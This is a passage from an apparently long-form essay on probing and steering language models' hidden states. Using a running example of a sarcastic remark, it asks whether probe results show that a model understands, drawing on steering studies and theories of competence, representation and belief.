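| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 65% | 34% / 28% | 15% / 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% / 45% | 52% / 19% | 28% / 10% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 72% / 61% | 38% / 16% | 24% / 11% |
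| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62% / 61% | 26% / 47% | 21% / 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88% / 91% | 29% / 15% | 8% / 19% |

The researchers used the correct label to decide which way to steer each item, so the corrections may not be readings recovered from the hidden states. If a model had wrongly answered "literal", they pushed it towards "metaphoric". With only two labels, any direction that reliably reverses the answer would correct these errors, even if the hidden states contained no information about the sentence. Steering also reversed between 33% and 75% of the labels on small sets of sentences that Llama 3.1 8B had labelled correctly.

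A fairer test would exaggerate whatever the state already contains, without using the correct label. For example, a researcher could measure how far a state lies from the average along the metaphor direction and double that distance. This should correct a wrong answer when the state lies on the correct side of the average, but not when it lies on the wrong side. Li and colleagues also don't report how often a probe is right on the sentences the model mislabels, so we can't tell from their study how many of those errors occurred despite a correct reading in the state.

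The explanations are better evidence that the directions affect meaning, because the models weren't choosing between the words "literal" and "metaphoric". Steering changed Llama 3.1 8B's explanation of "icy" in "icy pavement" from "extremely cold and slippery" to "extremely cold and unfriendly", a metaphorical reading that the phrase doesn't support. This doesn't show how the model interprets "icy" without steering.

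The effect on explanations also required five times the strength used for the labels. The judge was told to count emotional or abstract descriptions as metaphorical, so a direction that only favoured emotional words would score well. One of the researchers checked 100 Gemma 2 9B outputs and agreed with the judge on 79%, but a comparison with random directions would be needed to show how often an equally strong push changes the explanation anyway.

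Finally, the study compared steering along the mean difference with steering along a logistic regression probe's direction. Each score is the change in the model's preference for a label as a share of the original gap between literal and metaphorical sentences, so 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete reversal. For Llama 3.1 8B on adjectives, the mean difference scored 0.23 when steering one way and 0.47 the other, compared with 0.04 and 0.05 for the probe. The probe's direction did better on the two Gemma models. Li and colleagues also report that steering from literal to metaphorical is easier than the reverse. The explanations mostly fit this, but for the paraphrase task, the main text and the appendix assign the same two scores to opposite steering directions.

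### What does a failed probe show?

We can conclude that a model isn't using some information only if every possible probe for it does no better than chance. Elazar and colleagues write that the failure of one probe is enough. In one of Jiang's networks, repeated removal left a new linear probe at 51.4%, where chance is 50%, but the network still solved the task as well as before. The information evidently survived in a form the linear probe couldn't read, or the network had another way to reach the answer.

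The four versions of Barb's reply about Paul's parties show how a linear probe can miss sarcasm. Suppose that a hidden state holds her attitude to the parties in one entry and the tone of her words in another, each as 1 or −1. As with word counts, no weighted sum can identify the replies in which the two conflict, but a probe that multiplies the entries would be right every time. At this layer, the model has encoded both facts it needs to recognise sarcasm but has not combined them, though later layers may.

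How researchers train a probe also matters. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied wrong solutions to math problems, including some that one step had ruined and others where the model could still have reached the right answer from every point they tested. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to predict whether the final answer was right gave the ruined solutions higher scores than the recoverable ones in 76% of pairs. A probe with different labels and training did so in only 40%, although both read the same hidden states.

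None of the single probes that Subhnil and colleagues tested located the ruinous step more accurately than a rule based only on solution length. They limit this finding to the probe designs, labels and layers they tried. Another of their results supports that caution. A classifier was better at separating ruined solutions from problems the model could not solve at all when it was given the output of a transcoder than when it was given the hidden states at the same layers. A transcoder is a fixed network that re-expresses part of the model's computation as a much longer list of features.

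## What do probing results show about understanding?

Suppose that Barb dreads Paul's parties and tells Alan, "I wouldn't miss it for the world." A model classifies the remark as sincere, but a probe on its hidden states labels it sarcastic. The probe also beats a strong text baseline and correctly labels most of the remarks that the model gets wrong. Researchers who accept these results can still disagree about whether the model understood Barb, because their standards for understanding differ. Some would say that the model had the ability but failed to show it. Others would want evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects. On a response-based view, a model that classifies Barb's remark as sincere hasn't understood her, whatever its hidden states contain.

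### Competence without performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to language models, treating probes as a measure of competence and answers as a measure of performance. The researchers tested six models on grammar and word meaning, not pragmatics, with pairs such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". On syntax, the models scored 56.1%, barely above guessing, when a prompt asked which sentence was better, while a probe on the last layer scored 97%.

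He and colleagues conclude that the models' competence exceeds their performance. They also found that models trained to follow instructions gave better prompted answers about grammar than base models but had nearly the same probe scores, as one would expect if the training mainly helped the models express what they already encoded.

The probe's scores and the models' scores aren't directly comparable. The probe learned from labelled sentences and judged them one at a time, while the models had to compare two numbered sentences without any examples. The researchers adjusted the probe scores for how well a probe did when random vectors replaced the hidden states. This adjustment can expose a probe that memorises individual sentences, but it can't show how well a text classifier would do, because a random vector holds no information about a sentence's words.

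*XCOMPS* (2025) also describes probing as a direct measure of competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence differently, as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They say a competent model can still fail if the task demands an unrelated skill, if the model has too little computation before it answers, or if another process in the model interferes. As an example of too little computation, one experimental model had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because something was too big. The model ranked "jars" higher after a few internal processing steps, and ranked the right answer, "glow sticks", higher after more.

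On this definition, a model can be competent even if a probe fails. For example, it might recognize Barb's sarcasm only by reasoning in writing, in which case a probe at the end of the prompt would find nothing. A probe can also succeed on a model that lacks competence, if no prompt or amount of computation leads the model to use the information the probe detects. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) likewise defines linguistic competence as the ability to use one's knowledge of a language, which a probe alone can't demonstrate.

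### Does the model represent the sarcasm?

Some philosophers hold that to represent something is to carry information about it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that, on this theory, probing results bear directly on whether models represent the world. But as the information-theoretic objection to probing showed, the text of the conversation also carries the information that Barb is being sarcastic. If carrying information were enough for representation, the text would represent her sarcasm too.

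*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a model's hidden states represent a property in a task. The hidden states must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform the task, and the hidden states must be capable of misrepresenting the property. Harding applies these criteria to parts of a model and makes no claim about whether the model as a whole understands anyone.

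To test for use, a researcher changes the hidden state so that probes become less certain about sarcasm, and checks whether the model's output gets worse. Harding measures a probe's uncertainty by its entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum covers the possible labels. A probe that gives "sarcastic" a probability of 0.95 has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, and one that gives 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit. The change must raise the entropy of every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for how the later layers read the state. It must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost the same. That is a lot to ask for sarcasm, because it goes together with criticism and annoyance. Harding expects researchers to relax this condition in practice.

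The misrepresentation criterion distinguishes a state that is wrong about sarcasm from one that contains no information about it. Harding uses misrepresentation to explain why a model fails on a particular input. Barb's remark doesn't fit this explanation easily. If the probe is a good guide to how the later layers use the hidden state, the state represents her sarcasm correctly and the error arises later. If the later layers use the state differently from the probe, the state may misrepresent her sarcasm, even though researchers can decode the right label from it. We can't tell which is true from the probe's success.

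Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that a correct representation can also produce failure. Someone who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but they still have a map. Yetman therefore requires a representation to help produce robust behaviour related to what it represents, whether or not that behaviour succeeds. A model that detected sarcasm and, because of it, consistently gave the literal meaning would meet this condition, but one that did not use the information would not. Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task, because a representation of sarcasm should help to explain what the model does across many tasks. Like Harding, Yetman leaves open whether representing something amounts to understanding it.

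#### Does the model believe that Barb is being sarcastic?

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set criteria for a different claim, that a model internally marks statements as true or false in a way that resembles belief. A sarcasm probe reads a property of Barb's remark, while a belief probe would read whether the model treats the statement "Barb is being sarcastic" as true. A model could encode the sarcasm and still mark that statement as false.

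Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, which a representation can meet to different degrees. For Barb's remark, they would work roughly as follows.

- Accuracy: the probe's readings are mostly right on statements whose truth is well settled.
- Coherence: "Barb is being sarcastic" and "Barb is not being sarcastic" get opposite readings, and rewording either statement makes little difference.
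- Uniformity: the method that reads beliefs about Barb also works for other subjects, such as cities or numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, as it would on a belief, to decide what to write.

The accuracy criterion is hard to apply to pragmatics because annotators often disagree about what a speaker meant. It is also too weak by itself. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that appeared to detect whether a model believed a statement. When they added negated statements to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

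### Understanding as a suitable response

If Alan hears Barb's remark and saves her a seat, he has probably misunderstood her. On the response-based view, saving the seat is part of the misunderstanding, not just a sign of an inner mistake, because responding suitably to a speaker is part of understanding them.

This view resembles dispositionalism about belief. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains, dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to have suitable dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. If we extend the idea to understanding, then when Alan understands Barb, he is disposed not to save her a seat and to be surprised if she comes. Dispositionalists disagree about whether the dispositions must include conscious experiences.

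This answers the objection to the response-based view that Alan might understand Barb and reply, "Great, see you there!" as a joke. One literal reply doesn't count for much if he otherwise acts like someone who knows she isn't coming. Likewise, a single wrong answer doesn't show that a model misunderstood her, so researchers would have to test its responses in many situations.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses "functional understanding" for roughly this ability, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks. It distinguishes this from human-like understanding, which it says models lack.

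*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) sets a stricter standard, drawing on the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle. It treats understanding as a status within a shared practice, in which people use words, correct one another and adjust to each other's responses. On this account, calling understanding an internal property of a system is a category mistake. A model doesn't take part in the practice, so even faultless replies to Barb wouldn't show that it understood her.

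Not everyone who bases meaning on shared practices reaches this conclusion. In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2025) describes Reto Gubelmann's view that the norms of a community's language leave traces in training data and that models can in principle learn those norms. Gvoždiak also argues that pragmatic theories in Grice's tradition rely on assumptions about human speakers that fit language models poorly. If so, the standard for a suitable response may need to change when one party is a machine.

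### Where the verdicts on Barb's remark differ

On most of these views, the probe's label and the model's wrong answer aren't enough to show whether the model understands Barb's remark, so the conclusion depends on the results of other tests. The table gives three invented outcomes in which the model calls the remark sincere and the probe labels it sarcastic.

| What other tests find | Is the model competent? | Does it represent the sarcasm? | Does it respond with understanding? |
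|---|---|---|---|
| A new threshold for "sarcastic" corrects most wrong answers, and removing the encoded sarcasm worsens the answer scores | Yes, an output bias hid its competence | Yes | Perhaps, if its other responses fit the sarcasm |
| No prompt or extra computation helps, and removing the encoded sarcasm changes nothing | Yes for He and colleagues; Millière and Rathkopf's definition gives no reason to say so | No, the information is there but the model doesn't use it | No |
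| Asked to order food for the party, the model leaves Barb out, but it includes her if researchers remove the encoded sarcasm | Yes | Yes for ordering food | Partly, because it acts on her meaning but describes it wrongly |

The views differ most on the second outcome. If a probe's success is enough for competence, the model is competent at recognising sarcasm even though nothing it does depends on the information. Competence would then be a fact about what an outside classifier can learn from the model's hidden states, and a poor guide to how the model will treat Barb.

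In the third outcome, the direct question makes the model look worse than it is. On Harding's criteria, the model represents sarcasm when it orders food, but researchers would need another test to find out whether it also does so when it answers the question. Yetman would look at whether the same information guides its behaviour in other situations. On the response-based view, the food order is part of the evidence that the model understood.

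Harding points out that a single hidden state carries information only relative to a way of reading it, which researchers establish from many other examples. Another equally accurate probe might therefore label Barb's remark differently, as with the probes for rhetorical questions.

### Do people get the same benefit of the doubt?

Hidden competence is familiar from research on children. Infants aged six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word. A test that required speech would underestimate what they know. Psychologists call such extra requirements task demands.

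Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether task demands hold back less capable models more than capable ones. They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On two reasoning tasks, the models either produced an answer or chose from fixed alternatives. For word prediction and grammar, they either asked the models for a judgement or directly measured the probabilities the models gave to words or sentences.

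For tasks scored as right or wrong, they calculated the demand gap from the model's accuracy on the easier format, p_low, and the harder one, p_high:

gap = ln[p_low / (1 − p_low)] − ln[p_high / (1 − p_high)]

If a small model scored 80% and 50%, the gap between its scores would be 1.39 in log-odds. A larger model that scored 95% and 90% would have a gap of 0.75.

The gap generally shrank as models grew, and the effect was statistically significant for three of the four abilities. The exception was reflective reasoning, which Hu and Frank tested with problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. Hu and Frank also followed one model through its training and found that the easier formats revealed its word prediction and analogy abilities earlier.

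An easier format can also make a model look better than it is. On the reflective problems, small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one, but they preferred various odd answers to both. A forced choice between the correct and tempting answers would count this as success. A model might also rate "sarcastic" above "sincere" for Barb's remark while giving most of its probability to something irrelevant.

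The study tested neither pragmatics nor probes, and its findings only partly support the idea of hidden competence. An infant's gaze is the infant's own behavior, and the probabilities Hu and Frank measured are the model's own output, but a sarcasm probe's label comes from outside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. If a child's brain scan differed between sarcastic and sincere remarks, but the child never reacted differently to them in any way, we would hesitate to say the child understood sarcasm.

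With people, we usually justify a claim of hidden competence by removing the obstacle. A tired friend who takes Barb literally may get the joke the next morning without anyone explaining it. For a model, we could simplify the answer format or allow more time to reason. Training wouldn't be equivalent, because it could create the ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a base model that can't answer a false-belief question in the required format but may show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to different completions.

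Comparisons between language models and people also need equal conditions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people outperformed models on nested sentences after receiving instructions, training and feedback that the models did not get. When another researcher added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

It is also unclear which obstacles excuse a model's failure. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses models that fail to count the letters in "strawberry", partly because they receive the word as a few larger pieces. This seems more like a problem of perception than of reasoning. Text also leaves out Barb's tone of voice, so missing sarcasm that only her tone would reveal does not show that a model lacks competence.

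Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. A strict output format clearly qualifies, and so does a general bias towards the word "sincere". But suppose the model encodes Barb's dread of the party and still answers according to the usual meaning of "I wouldn't miss it". Judging when the context should override the usual meaning is a large part of understanding sarcasm, so this failure isn't independent of the ability. A probe's success here would show that the model had done some of the interpretation, but it would be misleading to call the remaining failure merely one of performance.

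*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) also asks whether the distinction between competence and performance makes sense for language models. It makes sense for Barb's remark if researchers can identify what keeps the model from responding correctly and show that it responds correctly without that obstacle. If competence means only that a probe succeeds, calling the model competent adds nothing to the probing result.

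### What does the label "sarcastic" leave out?

A probe can only assign labels that researchers give it. To understand Barb, Alan also needs to know how she feels, what she is mocking and why, all of which can vary even when the remark is the same.

| Background to "I wouldn't miss it for the world" | Attitude | Target | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul makes every guest sing karaoke | Dread | The party | She hates singing in public |
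| Alan has asked her four times this week whether she is going | Irritation | Alan's nagging | She has already answered him |
| Paul boasts that nobody turns down his invitations | Contempt | Paul's vanity | She finds the boast absurd |

A probe that labels all three remarks "sarcastic" is right each time, but in the second case Barb may well be going to the party. A model that detected her sarcasm but mistook the party for the target of it could wrongly tell Paul that she was not going.

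The label "sarcastic" can leave out much of what a remark means. If there were four possible attitudes, three targets and four reasons, all independent and equally likely, a sarcastic remark would have 48 possible readings. Choosing among them would take log₂ 48, or about 5.6 bits of information, none of which the label provides.

Researchers could train separate probes for attitude, target and reason, using only sarcastic remarks. They could keep Barb's words the same and vary the background, as in the table. Even if all three probes worked, the model might not connect the attitude, target and reason. For example, if Barb mocks the party and her friend Carl mocks Alan in the same conversation, the hidden states might carry both targets without recording who is mocking which. Researchers could test this by swapping the speakers. If the hidden states do record who is mocking which, the output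 of a probe for Barb's target should change.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) helps explain why these connections matter. It defines understanding as having a mental model of a subject, an internal representation whose parts are related in a similar way to the parts of the thing itself. Such a model can be tacit. Alan's model of Barb's remark would connect her dread to the karaoke, so if he heard that Paul had cancelled the karaoke, he would expect her to feel differently. He could not infer this from the label "sarcastic" alone.

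A language model might get some of these connections right without working as a person does. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that research on models' internal workings, when interpreted through a theory of understanding, makes it hard to maintain that models merely imitate patterns. They also note that, unlike people, models rely on several dissimilar mechanisms in parallel. For example, a model might detect sarcasm from a mismatch between Barb's words and her attitude, but guess that the target is whoever was named last. Beckmann and Queloz propose tiers of understanding instead of a yes-or-no verdict.
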